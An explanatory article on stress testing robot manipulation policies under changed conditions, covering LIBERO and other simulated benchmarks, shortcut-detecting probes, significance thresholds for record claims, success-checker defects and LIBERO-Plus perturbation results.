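# Stress testing robots outside the conditions they were trained on

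## What a robot's test score measures

Stress testing a robot means running it under difficult or unusual conditions to find where its performance breaks down. Engineers do this because ordinary tests are easy. A laboratory teaches the robot a task from recorded examples, tests it in nearly the same surroundings, and reports the share of attempts that worked. A robot can score close to 100% on such a test and still fail as soon as somebody bumps its camera.

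### The terms, on one robot

For example, a robot arm bolted to a table, with a camera above it, might have to pick up a can of soup and put it in a basket. The program that turns the camera images into movements is the robot's *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. A policy that also takes a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Most VLAs learn by imitation. A person steers the arm through the task dozens of times, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the person's movements.

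Those demonstrations cover certain can positions, certain lighting and perhaps a single camera angle. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the demonstrations came from and how often each one occurs. An *i.i.d. test* (short for "independent and identically distributed") draws its situations independently from that same distribution. A condition is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, when it is absent from the training data or very improbable given that data. Low sun shining into the lens would be OOD for an arm whose demonstrations all took place in the morning.

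One complete attempt at the task is a *rollout*, and the *success rate* is the share of rollouts that reach the goal. This rate depends on how the tester defines the goal. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies*, counted "put knife on plate" as a success only if the knife lay stably, the gripper had let go and the plate was still standing where it began. A looser rule could give the same robot a higher score. The success rate also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so an arm that drops the can on the basket's rim and an arm that never moves both get a zero. For that reason, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, recommend also recording completed sub-tasks, the type of failure and the length of the arm's path.

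The *nominal condition* is the standard, unaltered setting, and a *perturbation* is a deliberate, controlled change to it. A *perturbation axis* is one kind of change that a tester can vary separately, such as camera position or lighting. *Severity levels* are fixed steps along an axis, such as shifting the camera by 2, 5 or 10 cm. A perturbation is not necessarily OOD. If the people who recorded the demonstrations often moved the camera, the training data already includes shifted camera views.

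### LIBERO

The soup can comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that researchers use very widely to score VLAs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study something else, namely how well a robot that learns tasks one after another keeps its old skills and reuses them. They generated 130 tasks and supplied 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA papers mostly report four suites of ten tasks:

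- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate, but the scene has two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
- LIBERO-Object asks for a different object each time.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed and changes what the robot should do with them.
- LIBERO-Long holds ten longer tasks, which Liu and colleagues split off from a larger suite of 100.

The simulator scores each rollout with a formula, such as "the drawer is open and the bowl is in it", and ends the rollout as soon as every part of the formula is true. A formula like this includes no penalty for knocking over the ketchup along the way.

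Each task comes with 50 stored starting states, so one pass through a suite is 500 rollouts. The time limit is 280 steps for Spatial and Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long, or 14 to 26 seconds at 20 steps per second. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, found that in six of LIBERO-Object's ten tasks the target object starts in the same place all 50 times. In the other four, its starting position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All of these positions are within 4.8 mm of a position in the training demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, state formally that the instruction, surroundings, objects and success rule are identical in training and test, and only the layout differs a little.

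LIBERO is therefore close to an i.i.d. test over a very narrow distribution. Its score is a reasonable check on whether a policy learned what the demonstrations taught, but it is misleading as a measure of how well the policy puts soup in baskets in general.

### What an average leaves out

Ide and colleagues treat success as a quantity S(m, c), the expected success of model m under conditions c. A robot at work meets many conditions, and its overall rate is the average of its rates in each, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the soup-can arm succeeds 98% of the time in ordinary light. For 5% of its operating time low sun shines into the camera, and there it succeeds 20% of the time. The overall rate is

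0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.941, or 94.1%.

The arm's overall score is 94.1%, but in the late afternoon it fails four times out of five, and about two thirds of all its failures fall in that 5% of its time. A *competence gap* is a set of conditions in which a robot performs much worse than its average suggests. Another arm might succeed 94.1% of the time in every kind of light. A curtain would prevent most of the first arm's failures but none of the second's. The 94.1% is also accurate only if the test included afternoon sun in the right proportion. A laboratory that tested only in the morning would report 98%.

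Ide and colleagues found a gap of this kind in LIBERO-Object. They moved the target object 4 to 12 cm from its usual place and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Some of the new positions might have made the task impossible, so they kept only the 27 of 50 where a separate model, VLA-JEPA, succeeded at least 75% of the time. They tested two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5. X-VLA's score fell from 97.8% at the standard positions to 22.1% at the shifted ones, and π0.5's fell from 98.2% to 89.5%.

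The result may depend on the selection step, since a different reference model would have kept different positions. Ide and colleagues repeated the step with other reference models and other thresholds. Whenever the reference kept positions on at least three tasks, π0.5 led X-VLA by between 59.5 and 71.0 points. All the tests were in simulation, with one object moved. Still, the two models' standard scores gave no reason to prefer either.

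### Why small errors grow

A robot works in *closed loop*, meaning that its actions change what it observes next. One mistake can therefore lead to another, whereas an image classifier that mislabels one photograph does not affect the next. If the gripper nudges a can 2 cm while reaching for it, the next image shows the can where no demonstration had one. The policy is less reliable there, so its next movement is likely to be worse. Robotics researchers call this *compounding errors*, and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it in similar terms.

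Good performance on recorded data is weak evidence that a robot will perform well live. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), a policy can closely match the expert on the expert's own data and still make exponentially more error when it runs by itself. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially even in systems whose physical dynamics are stable.

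If a rollout lasts 200 steps, which is ten seconds at LIBERO's rate, and each step has an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, about 13% of attempts (0.99^200) would finish without one.

Errors waste a larger share of a long task than of a short one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) sets out the reasoning, which supports an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If the chance of error at each step is ε, the first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the policy never recovers, it wastes the remaining H − t + 1 of its H steps. Added up over all t, the expected waste grows in proportion to εH² while ε is small, and it cannot exceed H. At one error per 10,000 steps, a 200-step task loses about 2 steps on average and a 400-step task about 8.

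The 13% figure assumes that errors are independent, so that the chance of error at step 120 is 1% whatever happened at step 119. This is false in closed loop. *HELM* (2026) reports an annotation of 83 failed LIBERO-Long attempts by OpenVLA, an open-source VLA. In 26% of them, the robot had carried on from a state that an earlier failure had spoiled. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the multiplication but replaces the constant 99% with a separate conditional probability for each step.

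Other departures from independence raise the real success rate above 13%. Many errors are not fatal, because an arm that misses the can may try again. Errors also cluster. Suppose half of all attempts are in good light with no errors, and half are in glare with a 2% chance of a fatal error per step. The average risk per step is still 1%, but about 51% of attempts now succeed.

It is also unclear what should count as a step. A VLA usually predicts a batch of movements and executes several before it takes in a new image. In the models that Ide and colleagues tested, the default number ranged from 7 to 50. With ten movements per image, 200 steps contain 20 decisions, which should mean fewer chances for errors. But a robot that takes in images less often also corrects itself less often, and when Ide and colleagues set the number to ten, five of six models improved on all four LIBERO suites. The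 13% is better used as a warning about long tasks than as a forecast for any particular robot.

One standard remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The policy runs, an expert supplies the right action for the states it actually reached, and those examples are added to the training data.

### How many attempts are enough

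Trials on physical robots are slow, so published success rates often rest on very few of them. A robot that succeeds in nine of ten trials scores 90%, but its true success rate could plausibly be little more than half or close to 100%. The exact 95% confidence interval, which covers the true rates that would not make this result too surprising, runs from about 55% to about 99.7%. A robot at the lower end would still succeed in at least nine of ten trials 2.5% of the time, and a robot at the upper end would fail at least once in ten trials 2.5% of the time.

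If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance of n attempts in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, and a perfect record would be even less likely at higher failure rates. So 100 attempts without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, and 300 put it at about 1%. This is also why it takes so much driving to prove a car safe by mileage alone.

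Both calculations assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest. A score of 98% on 500 rollouts has an interval of roughly 96% to 99%, but this covers only chance variation within the conditions that the tester sampled. It does not account for results under other conditions, such as X-VLA's 22.1% with the target can moved a few centimetres. Running the same 50 starts ten times would narrow the interval further without testing how the robot performs when the can is moved.

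### Sorting the changes: STAR-Gen

Nobody can test every condition, so testers need an orderly way to list what might change. Gao and colleagues propose one called STAR-Gen. It starts from a *base task*, which consists of a distribution of starting states, an instruction and a success rule. It then classifies any change to that task by which of three things it alters: the robot's initial image, the instruction, or how an expert would have to move. Each combination of one or more of these is a category, which makes seven categories, and Gao and colleagues define 22 axes within them.

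| What changes | Axes | Example for the soup-can arm |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 4 | A new tablecloth, or a moved camera |
| Instruction | 5 | "Put the red thing in the basket" |
| Movement | 2 | A much heavier can that looks the same |
| Image and movement | 5 | The can stands 8 cm to the left |
| Instruction and movement | 4 | "Put the can behind the basket" |
| Image and instruction | 1 | "The red can" becomes "the blue can", with new paint |
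| All three | 1 | A ketchup bottle replaces the can, and the instruction names it |

The category of a change depends on the base task. The instruction "pick up the orange object" changes only the wording if the base task is "pick up carrot", but it also changes the movement if the base task is "pick up apple".

Gao and colleagues measure change from a base task because comparing each scene with the training data is unworkable at scale. A new kitchen sink may differ from every sink in the data in colour, shape and camera angle, even though each of those features appears separately elsewhere in the data, so there is no clear answer to whether the robot has "seen" it. The researchers therefore recorded 10 or 50 new demonstrations of each base task and trained every main model further on them, which ensured that the starting point was in-distribution. Their results measure sensitivity to a change,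 but don't establish whether the changed scene was OOD for the full training set.

The evaluation included more than 1,600 trials on a real arm, with four base tasks and five trials per condition. Moving the camera caused some of the largest drops in success. MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell from 19 successes in 20 to 3, and OpenVLA fell from 14 to none. A re-implementation of the model π0 fell from 18 to 5, and all five successes came from the knife task, so its 25% average combines 100% on one task with zero on the other three.

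With only five trials, small differences between single conditions in this study mean little, because the exact 95% confidence interval for five successes out of five starts at 48%. A fall from 19 in 20 to 3 in 20 is far too large to be due to chance. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their groupings are subjective. STAR-Gen has no measure of whether a 10 cm camera shift is a bigger change than a reworded instruction, so whoever designs a particular test has to set the severity levels.

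### Four ways to stress test

The most common method is to test every policy on the same list of perturbations, written in advance. Yang and colleagues, at NVIDIA, suggest varying object placement, the number of objects, textures, lighting and camera pose. Using a fixed list makes the results comparable and repeatable. But the tests miss failures that the designers did not think of, and developers can train for the list once it is public.

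Instead of working through a fixed list of conditions, a search algorithm picks one, such as the angle of the sun or the position of the can, measures how close the arm came to failing, and uses the result to pick the next. It can find failures that no designer would have listed. Because the algorithm looks for conditions that cause failure, the number of failures it finds can't be used to calculate a failure rate unless the tester also knows how often each condition occurs in real use.

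Running a physical arm hundreds of times is expensive, so some researchers try to predict its failures from simulation or from the policy's own data. These predictions are more useful the more closely they match the real arm's behavior. Yang and colleagues propose checking the match by staging equivalent scenes in simulation and in reality and comparing the success rates.

Field evidence comes from driving logs, incident reports and recalls of robots already at work. The conditions are real and occur at their natural frequency. But nobody controls them, several things may have gone wrong at once, and the evidence may come only after somebody has been hurt.

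### OOD failure, rare conditions and overfitted tests

People often confuse three diagnoses of a disappointing robot. For example, if none of the soup-can arm's demonstrations contained low sun, its trouble with glare is a failure on out-of-distribution (OOD) input. You can establish this by looking through the training data, and the natural fix is to record demonstrations in the afternoon.

If 20 of 5,000 demonstrations did contain glare, however, the condition is rare in the training data but not absent. Improving on 0.4% of the examples reduces average error very little, so training that minimises average error can leave the policy bad at them. Adding more such examples, or giving more weight to the existing ones, may be enough to fix this. A large enough i.i.d. test would include this failure, but only about once in 250 rollouts, so it would barely change the average score.

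Developers can overfit a fixed test by trying many versions of a policy on the same 50 starts and keeping the best. The score then partly reflects those particular starts and overstates how well the policy performs. To check for this, developers can test the policy on new starts drawn from the same distribution. If the score drops, the original was inflated. If it drops only when the can is placed outside that distribution, the problem is out-of-distribution (OOD) failure.

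This check is hard to do on LIBERO because the test and training starting conditions are nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse of high-scoring models under small changes to memorisation, but a failure to generalise to new positions would look much the same. One experiment by Ide and colleagues has the same ambiguity. They trained π0.5 further on a single LIBERO-Object task. Its standard score stayed at 100%, while its success with the object in shifted positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. The new demonstrations included the standard starting conditions but not the shifted positions, so the standard score could not have shown the loss.

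## An audit of five benchmarks for robot arms

LIBERO's test conditions are nearly the same as its training conditions, but researchers still present its scores as evidence of progress. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted 79 new preprints with LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. The paper audited LIBERO and four other popular simulated benchmarks: CALVIN, SimplerEnv, RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0.

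The best way to check a benchmark would be to train many policies on the same demonstrations, rank them on the benchmark, and see whether a large set of real tasks gives the same ranking. Jiang and colleagues consider this impractical because retraining every policy takes too many resources and there is no agreed set of real tasks. They instead use four less demanding diagnostics, which check for shortcuts, gains too small to distinguish from chance, overfitting to the test, and training data collected very close to the test conditions.

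### The other four benchmarks

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for long sequences of written commands, with four table scenes, A to D. According to *OASIS* (2026), the training data are about 24 hours of people steering the arm in free play, and the test is 1,000 chains of five commands drawn from 34 subtasks. The score is the average number of commands completed per chain, from 0 to 5. Most researchers train on scenes A, B and C and test on D.

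*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced SimplerEnv, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups. Laboratories can use it to test a policy trained on real-robot data without the robot. Its test for the WidowX arm has four tasks, such as stacking a green block on a yellow one. Each task has 24 fixed starting states, which makes 96 rollouts in total. Policies for this test are usually trained on BridgeData V2, a collection of demonstrations on a real WidowX.

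RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 vary their scenes much more. *RoboCasa* (Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues) provides 120 kitchen scenes and more than 2,500 objects. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for a pair of arms and a library of 731 objects. RoboTwin 2.0 also randomises clutter, lighting, backgrounds, table height and the wording of instructions, according to *WAMotor* (2026).

### A policy that cannot read

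Jiang and colleagues tested whether a high LIBERO score requires understanding the instruction, as it is supposed to, by building a policy that can't read one. Their *probe* has about 0.09 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with OpenVLA's 7 billion. It combines DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on ordinary pictures, with a few simple layers that output movements, and it had no earlier training on robot data. Instead of the instruction, it receives a task number, which it looks up in a table of learned codes.

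This works because LIBERO's training and test instructions come from the same short list. LIBERO-Goal, for example, has ten possible commands, so a number from one to ten is enough to specify which one the policy should carry out.

The table compares the probe's scores with those of a widely cited VLA and with the best published result that Jiang and colleagues found. It excludes policies that had further training by trial and error.

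| Test | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, scenes A, B, C to D | 3.24 of 5 | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
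| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T-N1) | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv, WidowX | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

The probe comes within one point of the record on three of LIBERO's four suites, partly because Jiang and colleagues saved several versions of each network during training, scored them all on the test itself and reported the best. LIBERO has no separate validation set, and any developer could do the same. The final versions averaged 95.1%, compared with 97.6% for the best ones. They scored 94.8% on Goal and 88.0% on Long, which leaves only the Object result within a point of the record. They still beat OpenVLA on every suite, which a policy with no access to the words shouldn't be able to do on a test of language understanding.

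A separate group found the same kind of shortcut in a far smaller network. In *MINERVA*, Sendai, Matsushima and Iwasawa (2026) trained a policy with 0.54 million parameters on all 40 tasks, again using task numbers instead of language, and it averaged 95.1% over 2,000 rollouts. When they shuffled the task numbers within each suite for a slightly larger version, changing nothing else, its score fell from 96.75% to 6.5%. The network had been using the number to pick one of the 40 tasks it had learned.

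On CALVIN the probe matched some widely used policies but not the best ones, and Jiang and colleagues consider the shortcut there real but smaller. They take its low scores on RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa and SimplerEnv as a sign that those three have no such shortcut. But one small network's failure doesn't show that every network without language would fail. The probe's inability to read can't explain its low scores on RoboTwin 2.0, where it again had a task number, or on RoboCasa, where it was a separate network for each task. Jiang and colleagues point to the greater variety of objects and scenes. But the probe scored 60.4% on RoboTwin's clean tables and 59.4% on the randomised ones, so clutter and lighting explain little of its low score there. Variation in the objects might explain more, or the tasks may just be hard. The probe grabbed a roller every time but moved a stapler onto a pad only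 about 5% of the time.

The probe for SimplerEnv did read text, because BridgeData's instructions don't come from a short list. Its score of zero suggests that a small model trained on the standard real-robot data doesn't carry over to the simulator.

### How large a gain has to be

Most papers that claim a record report only an average. Suppose the old policy succeeds in 475 of LIBERO-Goal's 500 rollouts and the new one in 480. Whether the five extra successes mean anything depends on how the two policies did on the same starting states. Rollouts that both won or both lost give no information about which is better. If the new policy won w rollouts that the old one lost, and lost l that the old one won, then the test statistic is roughly

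Z ≈ (w − l) / √(w + l).

The gain is significant at the 5% level if Z is above 1.645. Jiang and colleagues use a slightly more exact version that calculates the variation within each task separately.

In the example w − l is 5, but w + l can't be calculated from the averages. If the new policy succeeded on every rollout where the old one did, plus five more, Z is 5/√5, or about 2.2, and the gain is significant. If the two policies failed on entirely different rollouts, 25 for the old and 20 for the new, Z is 5/√45, or about 0.7, and the gain could easily be chance.

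Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate two thresholds from the published averages. A gain below the *feasibility* threshold can't be significant under any pattern of wins and losses, while a gain at or above the *guarantee* threshold is significant under every pattern. For an old policy with 475 successes (95%), the thresholds are 3 and 11 extra successes, so a new policy needs 97.2% before its average alone shows a significant improvement. If the old policy is already at 98%, it has only ten failures left, and the new one has to eliminate seven of them to reach the guarantee threshold.

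By this standard, 19.8% of record claims are provably significant on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The remaining LIBERO claims are not necessarily false. Many fall between the thresholds, and some of those would pass if the papers reported the result of every rollout. The shares are higher on RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 partly because fewer papers have reported results there so far and the gaps between successive records are still wide.

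Even a significant gain may not come from the paper's method. The test treats each trained network as fixed, but training involves chance. When Sendai and colleagues trained one design three times with different random seeds, its LIBERO average ranged from 94.60% to 96.75%. A gain of a point or two could come from a lucky seed if the method was trained only once.

Jiang and colleagues want authors to publish the outcome of every rollout so that anyone can run the paired test. The test requires both policies to face the same situations, but Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Faster and Better?* that they often don't. Two RoboCasa runs with the same random seed can generate different kitchens for the same trial, and in RoboTwin the same scene can come with different instructions.

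### Moving the blocks within the training range

A policy can overfit a benchmark in two ways. It may fit the particular starting states in the test file, which Jiang and colleagues call *sample overfitting*. Or it may fit the narrow region those states come from but do worse in the rest of the range its training covered, which they call *distribution overfitting*.

CALVIN can be used to test for the second. In its training data the blocks start anywhere within a certain range, but the official test puts them in the same positions every time. Jiang and colleagues drew new positions from the training range and left everything else, including the 1,000 chains of commands, unchanged. X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 commands per chain, down from 4.17, and finished 459 chains, down from 709. The averages of two older policies also fell, GR-1's from 3.24 to 2.50 and RoboFlamingo's from 2.37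 to 1.87.

These failures are not OOD, because the training data included blocks throughout the range from which the new positions came. By contrast, Ide and colleagues moved LIBERO's target objects to places where no demonstration had put them. Scene D is new to the policies in the CALVIN experiment, but both the official test and the altered one use it, so its novelty can't explain the difference in their results.

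Overfitting may still not explain the whole drop. Some block positions are harder than others, for example because the block is awkward to grip, and the official positions may be easier. Running a scripted expert on both sets would help to separate the explanations, but Jiang and colleagues report no such control. They also observe that the later policies lost more, but the losses are similar as a share of starting scores, at 25% for X-VLA, 23% for GR-1 and 21% for RoboFlamingo. This is only slight evidence that policies have become more tuned to CALVIN over time.

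Sample overfitting seems to be negligible. Jiang and colleagues generated new LIBERO starting states with the benchmark's own generator and ran three high-scoring policies on them 10,000 times each. The largest change was a fall from 97.8% to 97.2%. New command chains for CALVIN changed the average by at most 0.11. There is thus no evidence that developers tuned these three policies to LIBERO's 50 stored starts. But LIBERO's generator produces a very narrow range of starting states, so new draws from it can't show how a policy would do with the soup can somewhere else on the table.

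The researchers altered SimplerEnv's block-stacking task in three ways and ran 288 rollouts per policy for each change. X-VLA's score fell from 59.7% to 31.3% when the blocks started on top of other blocks instead of on the table. CogACT, a weaker policy, scored about the same after that change, but fell from 20.8% to 9.7% when the instruction changed from stacking green on yellow to stacking yellow on green. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a single fixed camera makes a block's height hard to judge, so the stronger policies may act as if every block sits on the table.

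These changes are less clearly within the training distribution than those on CALVIN. Of BridgeData's 53,192 demonstrations, 41 ask for green on yellow and 30 for yellow on green, so the reversed instruction is about as common as the official one, but both are very rare. For the raised blocks, the evidence is mostly that words like "tower" appear in the instructions, and a demonstration that builds a tower may not start with one block already on top of another.

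### Training beside the test

SimplerEnv is hard because policies are usually trained on data from a real arm and then tested in a simulator. But its rules don't limit training data, so a developer can avoid the difficulty by training in the simulator. Jiang and colleagues deliberately did this, using a script to generate 120 demonstrations for each of the four tasks. They made five demonstrations around each of the 24 official starting states, shifting the objects by no more than about 2.5 mm in each direction and turning them by up to 15 degrees. They then trained a separate 22-million-parameter policy for each task.

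Together the four small policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts, or 94.8%. The reported result for X-VLA, a single model with 0.9 billion parameters trained broadly on real and simulated robots, was one rollout higher, at 92 of 96, or 95.8%.

Jiang and colleagues adjusted their demonstration script until it produced a policy that scored well, so 94.8% is not a fair estimate of how well such policies do in general. It shows only that a high score is possible without transfer from real data. The comparison with X-VLA isn't controlled either. X-VLA's 92 successes imply at least 20 out of 24 on the stacking task, or 83%, but it scored 59.7% in the audit's rerun. Jiang and colleagues attribute gaps like this to time limits, since several developers gave their policies more than the standard 60 steps.

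SimplerEnv is meant to evaluate policies made for real robots, so training on data close to the test defeats its purpose. A reader who knows where the training data came from can discount the score, but a leaderboard that lists only success rates doesn't include that information. Jiang and colleagues propose that benchmarks either restrict the training data or require developers to report how close it is to the test.

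### What a shortcut implies about other policies

The probe doesn't show that VLAs with high LIBERO scores can't follow instructions, and Jiang and colleagues reject that inference themselves. They compare the benchmark to a written driving test that people can pass by memorising the answers. Passing such a test proves little about a person's driving, though many people who pass can drive.

A high score is stronger evidence of competence when fewer incompetent policies get one. Suppose that half of all policies are competent and that 95% of those score above 97% on LIBERO. If only 5% of the incompetent ones score that high, a policy above 97% has a 95% chance of being competent. If 60% of them do, the chance is 61%, which is still above the initial 50% but makes the score only weak evidence. The probe shows that some incompetent policies get high scores, but it doesn't measure what share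 of the incompetent ones do among the VLAs that laboratories publish.

Finding that out requires tests on the VLAs themselves, and the results so far are mixed. X-VLA and π0.5 had nearly equal scores on LIBERO-Object, but when Ide and colleagues moved the target, only X-VLA's score collapsed. Jiang and colleagues don't report testing their probe with moved objects or cameras, so how well it handles a changed scene is unknown. It can't follow a new instruction, because it has no way to receive one. Sendai and colleagues tested their smallest policy on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, and its score fell from 95.1% to 46.7%.

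### Replies, and faults that the audit did not look for

The five benchmarks' creators do not appear to have published a reply. Some of the criticism concerns how other people use their work. LIBERO's creators, for example, designed it to study lifelong learning, not general competence. *RoboCasa365*, a larger successor to RoboCasa with 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens, offers the kind of variety that the audit recommends, though it isn't a response to the audit.

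The benchmarks that did better in the audit also have problems. All four diagnostics rely on each benchmark's *success checker*, the code that determines whether a rollout reached its goal. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 31 defects in the checkers for RoboTwin 2.0 and 18 in those for RoboCasa365. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to place an object on a stand, but the checker reported success while the gripper was still holding a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand. The checker tested whether the gripper had been commanded to open, not whether its fingers had let go. Other checkers rejected rollouts in which the robot had completed the instructed task.

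Errors like these can change which policy scores higher. In a RoboTwin task where the robot must place a shoe on a mat, Chen and colleagues found that the checker also required the toe to point in a particular direction, which wasn't in the instruction. A standard policy scored 65% and a faster approximation of it scored 68%. Once the checker accepted both directions, the standard policy led by 74% to 69%. When Song and colleagues fixed the defects they had found and rescored the same rollouts, the verdict changed in 9.1% of one policy's rollouts.

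## Robot arms tested with one condition changed at a time

The audit does not show how published VLAs behave when something in the scene changes. The direct way to test this is to change one condition, keep everything else the same and run the tasks again. If the success rate falls by more than chance would explain, the change caused the fall.

### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, did this with ten VLAs and seven perturbation axes:

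- Camera: the outside camera moves back to as much as twice its usual distance, swings around the scene within cones of 15 to 75 degrees, or turns on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Start pose: the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Light: the lamp changes colour or direction, and highlights and shadows come and go.
- Background: the walls, floor or tabletop get a new texture.
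- Noise: blur or fog degrades the image.
- Layout: extra objects appear on the table, or the target object stands somewhere else.

They generated 500 altered tasks for each suite on each axis, or 2,000 per axis and 14,000 in all. With 2,000 rollouts, chance moves a success rate by about two percentage points either way. The table gives success rates in percent for eight of the ten models, and its last row gives the average loss in percentage points across all ten.

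| Policy | Unaltered | Camera | Start pose | Language | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
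| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 30.2 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 39.4 |
| Average loss | | 62 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 23 | 40 | 30 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained version of OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once, and π0-FAST is a version of π0 that compresses its movements into a short code. The two models missing from the table are close relatives of OpenVLA-OFT and score within nine points of it in every column. Four of the ten models come from one family, so the study has fewer than ten independent cases.

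Moving the camera and changing the start pose reduced performance far more than the other changes did. Fei and colleagues call the perturbations modest and conclude that VLAs handle superficial changes, such as new light or a new background, better than changes that require an understanding of spatial geometry. The results can't quite establish this, because camera moves and lighting changes can't be measured on a common scale. Swinging a camera 75 degrees around a table is a large change by most standards, and a smaller range would have reduced performance less.

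The size of the start-pose change is also unclear. The paper gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 without a unit, but labels its example images with total changes in joint angle of about 3.2 to 3.6. If each of the arm's seven joints turned by 0.5, the total (the square root of the summed squares) would be only 1.3. Comparing policies within a column is safer, since every policy faced the same set of changes.

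The published benchmark contains 10,030 of the 14,000 altered tasks. Fei and colleagues removed those that all or most models had solved, and the scores on the remaining set differ from those in the table above, by more than ten points in a few cells. They also sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four reference models had succeeded, so the levels don't measure the physical size of a change. The reference models' success rates are almost certain to fall from level 1 to level 5, because level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved and level 5 contains those that none solved.

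### What the cameras contribute

LIBERO-Plus's camera tests move only the outside camera. OpenVLA-OFT also receives images from a camera on the arm's wrist, and that view stays as it was in training. To measure how much the wrist view helps, Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT without it. This version scored 95.3% under unaltered conditions, nearly the same as the original, but only 16.8% with the outside camera moved, compared with 59.7% for the original. Changed lighting lowered its score by 27 points, compared with 11 for the original.

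Fei and colleagues then replaced camera images with black frames. When every image was black, success fell to nearly zero. When only the outside view was black, three models still scored 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3%. They infer that changed lighting does so little harm because it mostly alters the outside view, while the wrist camera's close-up of the gripper and the object stays fairly stable.

The all-black result is also evidence that these policies don't simply replay a stored sequence of movements, since a pure replay would work even with black images. This evidence isn't conclusive, because no demonstration contained a black image. The policy may have failed because the input was unfamiliar, whether or not it normally relies on the details of the picture.

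Displacing a robot's wrist camera can hurt a policy more than displacing an outside camera. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) used a detailed simulator to test policies trained only on recordings of real robots, displacing each camera separately on two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. With the outside camera displaced, π0.5 succeeded 85% of the time, π0-FAST 45% and π0 50%. With the wrist camera displaced, they succeeded 60%, 25% and 10% of the time, respectively. The percentages are consistent with about 20 rollouts each, too few to trust any single comparison, but all three policies did worse with the wrist camera displaced. LIBERO-Plus doesn't displace the wrist camera, so part of OpenVLA-OFT's apparent robustness to camera changes comes from the choice of which camera to move.

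The layout column also combines two changes that have different effects. Fei and colleagues separated them and found that extra objects on the table barely affected five of the models, including π0 and π0-FAST. Moving the target object reduced performance much more. They conclude that the policies had learned where the target usually stands rather than what it looks like.

### Reworded, blank and swapped instructions

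Rewriting the instructions lowered scores by an average of 25 points, less than any other axis except background. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 15.6 points, even though some of the rewrites were strange, such as calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". To explain this, Fei and colleagues considered whether the model understood language well enough to follow the new wording, picked out a few keywords, or didn't use the instruction at all. They thought the keyword explanation unlikely because some of the rewrites had replaced those words.

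To decide between the remaining explanations, the researchers first gave the model a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object as before, so it didn't need the words there. But a policy might still use an instruction when it has one and fall back on how the scene looks when it doesn't.

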